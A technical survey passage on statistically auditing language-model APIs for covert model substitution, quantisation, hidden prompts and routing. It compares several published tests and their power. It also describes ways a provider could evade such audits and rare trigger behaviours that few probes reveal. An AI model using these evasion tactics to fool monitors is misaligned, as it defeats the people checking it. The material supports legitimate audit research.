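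Some services also report how many tokens a prompt contained. If that number is higher than the auditor's own count, the provider has probably added hidden text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, and found that 44% of the services reported counts that did not fit the model's official prompt format.

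The substitute behind an interface can be a smaller model from the same family, a model from another developer, or a fine-tuned version of the right model, which has been trained further on extra data. The hardest substitute to notice is usually a quantised version of the right model, which stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16 or 32. Quantisation makes a model cheaper to run and changes its output probabilities slightly.

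### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) proposed a test in 2024 that the later audits use as a baseline. The auditor picks a set of prompts and collects replies from the service and the reference model. The null hypothesis is that, on those prompts and with the same sampling settings, both systems give every possible reply with the same probability. This is closeness testing with one turn per session.

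Long replies almost never repeat exactly, so the auditor measures how similar they are instead of counting repeats. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average similarity of two reference replies) + (average similarity of two service replies) − 2 × (average similarity of one reply from each).

A kernel is a rule for measuring the similarity of two replies. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which they have the same token.

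Suppose the reference describes the sky as "clear blue" or "pale blue" with equal probability, and the service describes it as "pale blue" or "pale grey". Two replies from the reference always share the second word and half the time share the first, so their average similarity is 1.5. Two replies from the service always share the first word and half the time share the second, which also gives 1.5. A reply from the reference and one from the service match in each word position half the time, so their average similarity is 1. The MMD is therefore 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 1 = 1. If the systems matched, all three averages would be equal and the MMD would be zero.

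Even if the two systems match, the estimated maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) will differ from zero by chance in a finite sample. The auditor can measure this chance variation by pooling the replies, shuffling the labels "reference" and "service" among them many times, and recalculating the MMD after each shuffle. If the systems match, the true labels are equivalent to a random shuffle, so the original MMD is among the largest 5% of the shuffled values at most 5% of the time.

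The Hamming kernel uses only how often each token appears at each position, so it needs few samples but can miss large differences. Suppose the reference replies "red car" or "blue bus" and the service replies "red bus" or "blue car", each with equal probability. The two systems never give the same reply, but the MMD is zero because the word frequencies at each position are the same for both.

In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the models continued 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, for up to 50 tokens. The substitutes were quantised models and models that added a watermark, a hidden statistical mark, to their text. With an average of 10 replies per prompt, or 250 from each system, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

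Power varied widely around that median and was much lower against 16-bit weights when the reference used 32 bits. It also fell when the auditor compared characters instead of tokens, which is necessary when two models divide text into tokens differently. With character comparison and Llama-3.1 8B as the reference, power was 100% against 4-bit weights, 32% against a watermark and only 7% against 8-bit weights. Substituting an entirely different model was easier to detect, with power of 100% for every pair of models outside the Llama family and about 75% for some pairs within it. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

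In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine providers. Each service offered one of four Llama models. Because an honest provider might run the model at 32 or 16 bits, the null hypothesis allowed either. They rejected it only if the service differed from both versions, which kept each test's false-alarm rate at the chosen 1% whichever version the provider ran. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed a service if at least half of the tests rejected the null hypothesis.

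Eleven of the 31 services failed, including all of Perplexity's. Each audit cost less than a dollar. For the smaller models, the auditors also used coding problems and general instructions as prompts, and these produced more failures than the Wikipedia passages. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, and says that none of the providers learned of the results before publication.

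### Where text comparison fails

Cai and colleagues found that several ways of comparing text failed to detect quantisation. They trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 replies from each version. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. In earlier work by other researchers, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models from one series with about 80%.

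Researchers also asked each model what it was 500 times. The replies named the model family and the developer but not the size or numerical precision, and direct questions about those details got a reliable answer less than 5% of the time. Even the family name became unreliable when a hidden instruction told the model to claim to be Llama.

In their experiments, the power of Model Equality Testing against quantised versions of three smaller models was below 20%, and usually close to the 5% false-alarm rate. The test worked better on two 70-billion-parameter models, but lost its power when only one reply in five came from the 8-bit version. The median of 77.4% is higher, but it also covers 4-bit weights and watermarks, which are easier to detect.

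Cai and colleagues also sometimes measured a large MMD between two copies of the same model, even when one came from a reputable provider. A test that misses an 8-bit substitute may therefore still flag an honest provider that uses different serving software. Cai and colleagues conclude that token probabilities, when providers report them, are stronger evidence than text.

### Ranking each reply against the reference

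An auditor who can run the reference model can learn more from each reply. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) compares one reply from the service to each prompt with 100 replies from the auditor's own copy of the reference model. The test scores all 101 replies and records the rank of the service's reply.

If the service matches the reference, its reply is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land in any of the 101 places, whatever the distribution's shape. The ranks from many prompts, scaled to run from 0 to 1, should therefore be spread uniformly. The test breaks ties at random.

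To calculate the score, the auditor uses a copy of the model to rank all possible next tokens at each position from most to least likely. The score is the average of the natural logarithms of the reply tokens' ranks. For example, a reply whose three tokens ranked first, second and eighth scores (ln 1 + ln 2 + ln 8)/3 = 0.92. The auditor needs the reference model's next-token probabilities to rank the tokens, so the test works only for models whose weights are available.

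The Cramér–von Mises test then checks whether the ranks are uniform. It sorts the n ranks, sums their squared differences from n evenly spaced points, and adds 1/(12n). With four prompts, the evenly spaced points are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a total of 0.02, while ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. The test rejects uniformity at the 5% level when the total exceeds about 0.46.

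The null hypothesis is again that the service and the reference give the same distribution of replies. But the test can miss differences that leave the scores unchanged or that cancel out across prompts. For example, if the service's ranks were in the lower half on half of the prompts and in the upper half on the rest, the combined ranks could still look uniform.

Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and limited each reply to 30 tokens. Each audit sent 100 different prompts once each, which makes it hard for a provider to recognise as a test. They compared the rank test with Model Equality Testing by averaging each test's power over substitution rates from 0% to 100%:

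| Substitute | Rank test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt (six cases) | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

A jailbreak prompt is an instruction meant to disable a model's safety restrictions.

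The paper's introduction claims that the rank test outperforms the others in all settings, but these results don't support that for 8-bit weights, where neither test works well. The rank test also had more information in this comparison. Both tests sent 100 queries to the service, but the rank test also had token probabilities and 10,000 replies from the reference. Model Equality Testing used only text, on ten prompts.

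Using ranks instead of raw scores seems to matter. Another test pooled the same scores across prompts without ranking them, and it reached only 0.017 on the 4-bit Gemma. Scores vary from prompt to prompt, which probably hid the small effect of quantisation.

Tests on real services exposed a weakness of the Hamming kernel. Model Equality Testing always rejected Hugging Face's version of Mistral-7B, while the rank test rejected it only 19% of the time. The service left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every later character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, Model Equality Testing's rejection rate fell to 21%.

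### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for questions that distinguish models but whose answers don't change with the provider's settings. Most models answer easy questions alike and give inconsistent answers to very obscure ones. KBF therefore asks about facts in between, which a model only just knows or gets wrong in the same way every time. Each answer is a number, so a probe might ask for the length of a little-known river.

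In a test of four models, each model repeated its own recorded answers to these borderline questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. On easy questions, the other models matched the recorded answers 78% to 96% of the time, too often to distinguish the models well. On very obscure questions, the models repeated their own answers only 39% to 45% of the time.

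The auditor asks the reference model to propose facts, questions it about each one under several prompts and settings, and keeps the questions that always get the same answer. In a further round of questions, the auditor measures how often the reference model's answers differ from the recorded ones and calculates a 99% upper confidence limit on that rate. The null hypothesis is that the service's mismatch rate on these questions is no higher than this limit.

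For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the auditors kept 317 questions, and the reference model's answers differed from its recorded ones on about five. The upper limit on its mismatch rate is about 4.1%, or 13 mismatches in 317 answers. A service fails at the 5% level if it gives 20 or more mismatches. This calculation assumes the answers are independent, but KBF sends up to ten questions in one request, so a single faulty request could produce several mismatches.

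The main experiment used 16 commercial services from eight model families. Fang and colleagues counted a substitution as economically relevant if the substitute was in the claimed model's price tier or a cheaper one. KBF detected all 155 such substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, in which the service was the reference model. With only 16 controls, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 17% at 95% confidence. Another 28 controls in September 2026 also produced no false alarms, which would lower that limit to about 7% if all 44 are independent.

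Fang and colleagues also varied the hidden role instructions, the temperature (which controls how random the replies are) and the use of retrieved documents. KBF raised no false alarms in 30 controls and detected all 60 substitutions. Model Equality Testing also detected every substitution, but raised an alarm in 29 of the 30 controls. Its null hypothesis requires matching settings, so many of these alarms may have been correct rejections. They are false alarms only if the auditor wants to check the underlying model regardless of its settings.

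In the field, KBF flagged 7 of 28 services on six relay platforms. Six of the seven were offered as Anthropic's Claude models. On one platform, the supposed Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a mismatch rate of 43.8%, compared with 1.3% for the reference. Two of the flagged services were close to the threshold, with mismatch rates of 8.2% and 9.0% against 4.3% for the reference. Testing 28 genuine services at the 5% level could produce one or two false alarms by chance, so these two results are much weaker evidence than the others.

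### Which tool a model chooses

Many applications let a model act through tools, such as programs that send email or add calendar events. Some services return only the model's choice of tool and discard any text, so the earlier tests, which compare text, cannot be used on them. AgentProv compares the tool choices instead.

In one probe, the user asks to schedule a team meeting. The model can call *create_event*, *schedule_meeting*, *add_event* or *book_calendar_event*, which all have the same description. Models tend to call some equivalent tools consistently more often than others, probably because of their training. The auditor shuffles the order of the tools each time and also records replies that call no tool or contain a malformed call. The standard audit sends each of 20 such probes 50 times, for a total of 1,000 queries, each in a one-turn session.

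The null hypothesis is that the service and the reference choose each tool with the same probability on every probe. The test statistic adds up the squared differences between how often the two systems choose each tool. If the reference chooses three tools 70%, 20% and 10% of the time and the service chooses them 40%, 40% and 20%, the probe contributes 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14, apart from a constant factor. This statistic is also an MMD, with a similarity of 1 for identical choices and 0 otherwise. Exact matching works here because each probe has only a few possible outcomes, so they repeat often.

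On 36 open-weight models, AgentProv rejected all 630 pairs of different models and none of the 36 comparisons of a model with itself. Wang and colleagues then checked on 12 models whether the result depended on the tools' wording. They replaced the tools' names with random neutral ones and, separately, paraphrased their descriptions. Both times, AgentProv accepted all 12 self-comparisons and rejected all 66 pairs of different models.

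### What a rejection shows

Wang and colleagues ran Model Equality Testing, the rank test and AgentProv on several kinds of change, all at the 5% level. The following table gives the number of rejections:

| What changed | Cases | Model Equality Testing | Rank test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The whole model | 630 | 630 | 630 | 630 |
| Hidden system prompt added | 15 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
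| Hidden safety instructions added | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Hidden instructions for using tools added | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Weights reduced to 8 bits | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A rejection by any of these tests is evidence that the service differs from the reference on the auditor's probes, provided that the samples are independent and the auditor's copy of the reference is faithful.

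A rejection doesn't show that the provider swapped the model, as Miao and colleagues noted about their relay test. In the hidden-prompt experiment, Model Equality Testing rejected three of five models with unchanged weights even when the system prompt was a single space. Wang and colleagues count these rejections as false alarms because they want to identify the model. A customer who wants the service to behave exactly like the reference might count them as correct, especially if the hidden prompt were a jailbreak. AgentProv's tolerance of hidden prompts is therefore an advantage for identifying the model, but not always for checking that the service behaves like the reference. AgentProv also accepted a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B that both other tests rejected.

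Even a large difference doesn't prove that a service is running a different model. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference, by MMD, as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was. But the sample replies suggested that the service's text was less varied than the reference's. Asked to continue the same bibliography entry three times, the service named the same publisher and year each time, while the reference gave different continuations. A lower temperature could cause this without any change of model.

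An auditor who wants to know where a model came from can test whether it was derived from a particular source model, instead of whether the two are equal. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the source model answers wrongly but consistently, and checks whether a suspect model makes the same choices. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B made the same choice as the original on 39 of 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10. A fine-tuned copy should therefore pass this test, although an equality test would correctly reject it.

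A rejection does not show that the service is worse than the reference. On coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the MMD and the difference in accuracy (R² of about 0.39). Two models that both fail most of the problems can have a large MMD because they fail in different ways. In one such comparison, the service wrote incorrect code and a 4-bit model wrote nonsense. KBF can count a correct answer as a mismatch if the reference consistently gets that fact wrong. To show that a service is worse, the auditor has to score its replies, as researchers did when they compared relays on medical exam questions.

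A pass similarly applies only to the probes the auditor sent. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate the tool choices of a larger one on 48 probes. The small model passed AgentProv on those probes (p = 1.00) but failed on 12 new ones (p = 0.013).

### One turn at a time

None of these audits uses multi-turn adaptive questioning. Model Equality Testing, the rank test and AgentProv send prompts fixed in advance, and each session ends after one reply. Fang and colleagues' definition of an audit allows adaptive queries, but KBF adapts only to the reference model when choosing its questions and fixes them before contacting the service.

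Every session in these audits contains just one message. In these experiments, that is enough to catch nearly every swap to an unrelated model, but some faults can't appear in one turn. For example, a relay could run the right model but save money by forwarding only the customer's latest message, and it would pass all of these audits. A customer could expose it in two turns by giving the model a random number and then asking for it back.

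Auditors could also adapt their choice of probes between sessions. AgentProv's statistic is a sum over probes, so an auditor could use the first few hundred queries to find the probes that best separate the two systems, then use those probes for the remaining queries. Wang and colleagues use the per-probe breakdown only to explain a rejection after the test. An auditor who used it to choose probes would need to test on new replies, or use an e-process, to preserve the false-alarm rate.

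## When repeated sessions are not repeats of one system

The audits in the previous section treat every request as an independent draw from one fixed service. This assumption, premise 3 of the argument for interactive testing, can fail. The service may remember earlier sessions or change during the test. Its servers may produce slightly different numbers, or a router may divide the requests among several models.

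### Memory between sessions

A reset should clear everything the service stored during a session, but the tester usually has to trust that it does. Suppose a relay saves money by caching its replies, so that a repeated prompt gets the stored reply. A customer asks it the same yes-or-no question in 922 sessions. The reference model outputs "yes" half the time, and the customer will declare a difference if more than 55% of the replies are "yes". The relay runs the right model once and repeats the answer 921 times. If the first answer is "yes", all the others are too, so the customer flags the relay half the time, when the rate would be at most 1% if the sessions were independent.

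As with a hidden prompt, this is a false alarm only if the customer wants to identify the model rather than check the service's exact behaviour. Caching can also hide a swap. If a substitute outputs "yes" 60% of the time, there is a 40% chance that its stored answer is "no", in which case the relay passes.

Sending each prompt only once, as in the rank test, prevents this kind of caching, but a service could still keep notes about a customer and use them in later sessions. New accounts make that harder, though a tester cannot prove from transcripts alone that no memory remains.

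The tester can also treat all the sessions as one long session. An e-process still keeps its false-alarm bound, because it doesn't need the replies to be independent. Memory then becomes one of the differences the test can detect.

### Updates during the test

Suppose a relay runs the right model for the first 615 of 922 sessions and then switches to the substitute that outputs "yes" 60% of the time. The expected share of "yes" replies is 53.3%, which is below the threshold, so the customer declares a difference only about one time in seven. An e-process is better at detecting this switch if the tester spreads the stake over many possible starting points.

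The reference can change too. If a customer collects replies from the official service in March and tests a relay in June, an update to the service between those dates can make an honest relay appear to be serving a different model. But downloaded weights stay the same until somebody replaces the file.

### Why honest copies differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language-model server's order of addition depends on its processors, its software and how many other requests it is handling. Some models pass each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, and other customers' text can affect which parts are used. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which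 a Qwen3 model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token, and produced 80 different replies. Special software can remove this variation on one fixed type of machine, but providers use many types.

Two honest copies of a model therefore rarely have exactly the same reply probabilities. Suppose rounding moves the probability of a "yes" from 0.5 to 0.501. By the repeat-count formula, a customer who runs 9,210,341 sessions will reject the honest provider at least 99% of the time. Longer replies reduce the number of sessions needed. If every token is a choice between two words with the same 0.001 shift, the distance between the two copies' distributions of 1,000-token replies is about 0.025, and about 14,500 replies are enough. If a sequential test is certain to detect any difference eventually, it will reject the honest provider for even smaller shifts. The rejection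 is correct, because the null hypothesis of exact equality is false, but it gives the customer no reason to complain.

Real services often differ by much more than this. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared providers that offered the same three open models through OpenRouter. Their audit method, IRIS, requests short strings of random digits or bits, because different models produce different patterns when asked for random output. With 80 replies per provider to each of two prompts, they could distinguish 14 of the 15 pairs of providers. They attribute the differences to quantisation and low-level software. Hidden instructions or prompt formats could also contribute, since Karvonen and colleagues found that two providers in their own audit used an outdated format.

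### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

DiFR reduces the effect of chance by having the tester and the provider use the same random numbers, which are all determined by a starting value called the seed. In a common method, the server adds random noise to the model's score for each possible next token and picks the token with the highest total. Two copies with the same seed add the same noise, so they pick different tokens only if their scores differ.

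Suppose the reference scores "river" at 2.0 and "lake" at 1.9, and the noise adds 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the reference picks "lake". A rounding error of 0.01 would not change that. A quantised model that scores "river" at 2.15 would pick "river" instead, because its total would be 2.45. The tester would record a margin of 0.1, the amount by which "lake" beats "river" in the reference totals.

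The tester runs the provider's own text through the reference model, so one different token doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. Honest copies picked the same token as the reference model more than 98% of the time. The tester averages the margins over many tokens and checks whether the average is larger than in honest runs on various machines.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models, changing one setting at a time. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered service scores higher than a batch from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three:

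| Tokens | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The cache here holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, not finished replies. The paper's headline result is the 0.999 for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens. With at most 1% false alarms allowed, the figure is 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1.000 at about 1,000. The small temperature change remained hard to detect because honest runs on different hardware varied about as much. When the tester and the provider used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

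The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A provider can defeat a test of average surprise by adjusting a quantised model's temperature until the average matches the reference's. DiFR still detected the quantised model, because the provider has to match individual tokens.

This method needs the model's weights, and the provider must let customers set the seed and disclose how its software uses the seed to sample tokens. Outside customers therefore can't use it on closed models. A second version detects 4-bit weights from two tokens, but the provider has to send compressed records of the model's internal calculations, so the system is no longer a black box.

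At temperature zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the tester needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to audit five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, including the two with the outdated prompt format. A dishonest provider could pass such an audit by running the right model only at temperature zero.

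### Sending some requests to another model

If a router chooses a model at random for each request, premise 3 can still hold. Every request is an independent draw from the same mixture of models, but the mixture is closer to the reference than the substitute is. Suppose a test succeeds with probability p on the reference and p + A on the substitute, and a fraction r of requests goes to the substitute. The overall success rate is

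(1 − r)p + r(p + A) = p + rA.

The gap shrinks from A to rA, so the repeat-count formula becomes

N = 2 ln(1/δ)/(r²A²).

At r = 0.3, the number of sessions grows by a factor of 1/0.09, or about 11. With A = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the customer needs 10,234 sessions instead of 922. At r = 0.05, the customer needs 368,414.

IRIS needed far fewer queries than this rule predicts. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the reference and asked for 16 random zeros and ones. They ran an e-process with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5% for up to 200 queries, on 2,000 simulated streams of replies per setting. The average stopping times were:

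| Substitute | All requests swapped | 30% swapped | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another size from the same family | 8 | 28 | 3.5 times |
| A distinct model | 17 | 68 | 4 times |

At 30% routing, the test detected both substitutes in more than 99% of streams, and it raised false alarms on 0.45% of honest ones.

The increase is closer to 1/r than to 1/r² because these substitutes often give replies that the reference almost never gives. Zhang and colleagues call such a reply a "tell". Suppose half of a substitute's replies are tells and the reference produces none. If every request goes to the substitute, seven queries give a 99% chance of seeing at least one tell. If only 30% of requests go to the substitute, 15% of all replies are tells, and the same chance takes 29 queries. The tester needs to see only one tell, as in the earlier case of a reference that never passes a test, and mixing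 makes tells rarer. The 1/r² rule applies when the tester has to detect a small change in the frequency of replies that both models give.

This saving requires good evidence that the reference's tells are rare. If a tester sees none in 1,000 reference replies, the 95% upper limit on their rate is still about 0.3%. A tester who flags a service after a single tell can then send only 16 queries before the false-alarm rate might exceed 5%. If 10,000 reference replies contain no tells, the tester can send 166.

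In a larger experiment on 17 models, Zhang and colleagues therefore compared how often tells appeared in the audited stream and in the reference. This test follows the 1/r² rule. With 80 queries and 30% routing, it averaged 85% power with a 1.7% false-alarm rate. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models because the two models' replies were too similar. Only about half of all 272 pairs reached 95% power.

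The customer can also estimate r from the frequency of tells. If 5% of the reference's replies and 65% of the substitute's are tells, and the customer sees 23%, then r is about (0.23 − 0.05)/(0.65 − 0.05) = 0.3. A customer who doesn't know the substitute can only calculate a lower limit, here 0.19, by assuming that all of its replies are tells.

In IRIS's hardest case, the substituted requests went to the same model at a different temperature. The e-process declared a difference in about 1% of streams and otherwise reached the 200-query limit without a verdict. A small temperature change makes common replies slightly more or less common and produces almost no telltale replies. Suppose a model writes each random bit as 1 with probability 0.6 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.9, the probability is about 0.611. If 30% of requests use that setting, the overall probability is about 0.603. Even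 the best sequential test would need about 138,000 independent bits on average to detect this difference, and 200 queries supply only 3,200.

Routing can also be sticky, with one choice of model lasting for many requests. This does break premise 3. In a simulation with GPT-4o-mini as the claimed model and 30% of requests going to Llama-3.1-8B, 80 queries were always enough to detect the substitute when the router chose a model separately for each request. When a choice lasted for about 16 requests, power fell to 77%. Eighty requests then cover only about five choices, and the chance that all five select the claimed model is 0.7⁵, or 17%. The usual 95% confidence interval for r contained the true value only 35% of the time.

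Zhang and colleagues say that stickiness cannot raise the false-alarm rate, because an honest provider has no substitute to route requests to. This assumes that an honest provider's servers all behave alike. If requests stick to one of several slightly different servers, an honest provider's replies will be correlated too.

### Average and extreme deviations

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, divide time into windows and let a service's reply distribution change from one window to the next. Within a window, they explicitly assume that the distribution stays roughly constant and that repeated requests are approximately independent. They warn that caching, batching (processing several requests together) and sticky sessions could violate this. They also treat the reference's measured probabilities as fixed, so their error bars leave out any drift in the reference.

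The first measurement is average fidelity loss. The auditor uses 12 prompts to ask the service to choose among a few digits, sending each prompt 50 times. The auditor then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the service's choices and the reference's probabilities, and subtracts the divergence expected from chance alone, so a faithful service scores about zero.

The second, extreme fidelity loss, uses 20 replies of 500 tokens each. For every token, the auditor calculates its surprise under the reference (minus the logarithm of its probability) and subtracts the average surprise expected under the reference at that point. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the expected surprise is 0.325. The common token then contributes −0.22 and the rare one 1.98, and these contributions average to zero if the tokens appear in the expected proportions. The auditor averages the contributions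 over each reply, takes the absolute value, and looks at the largest values among the 20 replies.

Wu and colleagues audited seven services for DeepSeek V4 Flash, including the official one:

| Service | Average loss | Typical deviation of a long reply (median) | Extreme deviation (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | −0.001 | 0.0055 | 0.025 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.0075 | 0.022 |
| Ark | 0.159 | 0.0068 | 0.026 |
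| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.0061 | 0.017 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.0041 | 0.048 |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 0.0052 | 0.020 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.0088 | 0.054 |

All six third-party services differed from the reference in average loss, while the official one did not. Ranking the services by extreme deviation gives a different order. Aliyun had by far the largest average loss but a smaller extreme deviation than the official service. StreamLake had the lowest median but the second-highest extreme deviation. With 20 replies, the 95th percentile is almost the same as the second-largest value, so it depends on only one or two replies.

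They also compared these results with performance on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. DigitalOcean passed 83% of the shortest tasks and 14% of the longest. They suggest that rare large deviations matter more in long tasks. The evidence for this is weak because the average pass rate of five other services also fell, from 76% to 28%, and 47 of DigitalOcean's 56 failures were timeouts, which a slow server could cause.

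The audit didn't record whether requests shared a session, what order they were sent in, or which were retries, so nobody can check the assumption that they were independent. If one server handled each group of five requests and gave all five the same reply, 50 requests would contain only as much information as ten, and the reported p-values would be too small. Four more batches from DigitalOcean gave average losses between 0.121 and 0.148, so at least that service's result was fairly stable.

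### Remedies and their limits

The tester can interleave reference queries by sending each probe to the official service and the relay at about the same time, in random order. An update that reaches both services then affects both sets of replies. In their long-reply test, Wu and colleagues sent all seven services the same newly generated prompt in each round. Interleaving requires a live reference, which may no longer exist for an older model. It also fails if the relay adopts an update a few days late, and it doesn't make successive requests to the same service independent.

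To allow for the reference's own variation, the tester can run it on several kinds of hardware and flag a service only if it differs from the reference more than these runs differ from each other. This prevents most false alarms from numerical noise, but someone has to decide which runs count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one widely used software library differed from the others about as much as an 8-bit cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main honest set.

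Any tolerance also allows a dishonest provider to send some requests to a substitute model. If the substitute is at total variation distance d from the reference, a mixture that uses it for a fraction r of requests is at distance rd. A test that tolerates a distance of 0.02 therefore can't reliably catch a provider who sends 10% of requests to a model at distance 0.2, however many samples the tester collects.

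The tester can spread requests over random times and accounts, so that the result describes the service's average behaviour over the test period even if the service changes from day to day. If a relay uses a substitute on a random 30% of days, the tester needs to test on 13 days to have a 99% chance of sampling at least one of them, even if one day's requests are enough to identify the substitute. When routing is sticky, the tester should treat each day, not each request, as one observation. Random timing doesn't help if the provider can recognise the probes, and the result doesn't cover changes after the test ends.

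## Rare triggers and very large probe spaces

Premise 2 requires the tester to find a revealing test within the budget. Auditors who caught swapped models seldom had to search for one, because the substitute and the reference answered ordinary prompts differently. The search becomes hard when a system differs from the reference on only a few rare probes, which researchers call triggers.

### How many draws a rare difference takes

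If a randomly drawn probe reveals the difference with probability ε, then m independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

m = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − ε) is about −ε. For ε = 0.001, the tester needs 2,995 draws for a 95% chance of seeing the difference at least once, and 4,603 for a 99% chance.

The same calculation limits what a tester can conclude from a clean record. If n draws reveal nothing, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the share of revealing probes is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives an example from New Zealand, where 58 Maori females under 30 were newly diagnosed with cancer in 2006, with only 37 of the 75 types in the records among them. The other 38 types may still occur in this group. For any one type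 chosen in advance and then not seen, the rule only shows that it makes up less than about 5% of cases.

Engineers use the rule to certify expensive products, accepting one only if it completes a set number of trials without failing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies the method to software that sorts inputs into two classes.

This count assumes that the tester can recognise the difference from a single reply. Suppose instead that the reference and the substitute differ on only one probe in 1,000, where the reference answers "yes" half the time and the substitute 60% of the time. If the tester sends each probe once and pools the replies, the overall "yes" rates differ by only 0.0001, and the repeat-count formula gives 921 million queries. A tester who knows the reference's probabilities can instead draw 4,603 probes and send each one 2,608 times, which takes about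 12 million queries and still keeps both error rates at about 1%.

### How fast the number of probes grows

A secret string of 20 lower-case letters has 26²⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁸, possible values. If a system behaves differently only when it receives that string, a random string reveals the difference with probability 5 × 10⁻²⁹. Trying every string at a billion per second would take about 630 billion years.

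The number of possible conversations grows in the same way. With 100 possible messages at each of ten turns, there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ conversations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years.

The tester has to try every possible string, or all 10²⁰ conversations, only if the difference depends on the whole string or the whole conversation. Suppose instead that the substitute responds differently from the reference model whenever one particular message appears, at any turn. Ten conversations with ten different messages each can cover all 100 messages. If the trigger is two particular messages in a row, there are 10,000 possible pairs and each conversation contains nine, so covering them all takes at least 1,112 conversations. Covering every sequence of three messages takes at least 125,000.

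Guarantees about conversations weaken with length for a similar reason. If a model is guaranteed to behave safely with probability at least 0.99 at each turn, whatever came before, the guarantee for ten turns is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and for 100 turns it is about 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) obtains tighter bounds by assuming that conversations move among a limited number of modes, so that the bound can treat each mode separately.

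### When adaptivity helps the search

As with the combination lock, adaptivity does not help the tester find the secret string, because every wrong guess gets the reply that the reference would give. The tester could write down the whole sequence of guesses in advance and would find the secret on the same guess.

Computer scientists call this a needle problem. Doerr's (2018) *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* surveys how many queries such searches take. Trying |S| candidates in random order without repeats takes (|S| + 1)/2 queries on average, and no method does better for a needle. For the 20-letter string, that is about 10²⁸ queries.

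The search becomes easy if the replies show partial progress. Suppose two login pages both report how many of the opening letters of a 20-letter password are correct, and differ only in what they do after the correct password is entered. An adaptive tester tries up to 26 first letters, keeps the one that raises the count, and moves on to the second letter. It finds the whole password in at most 26 × 20 = 520 attempts. A preset tester must choose every attempt in advance, and the probability that 520 random strings include the password is about 3 × 10⁻²⁶.

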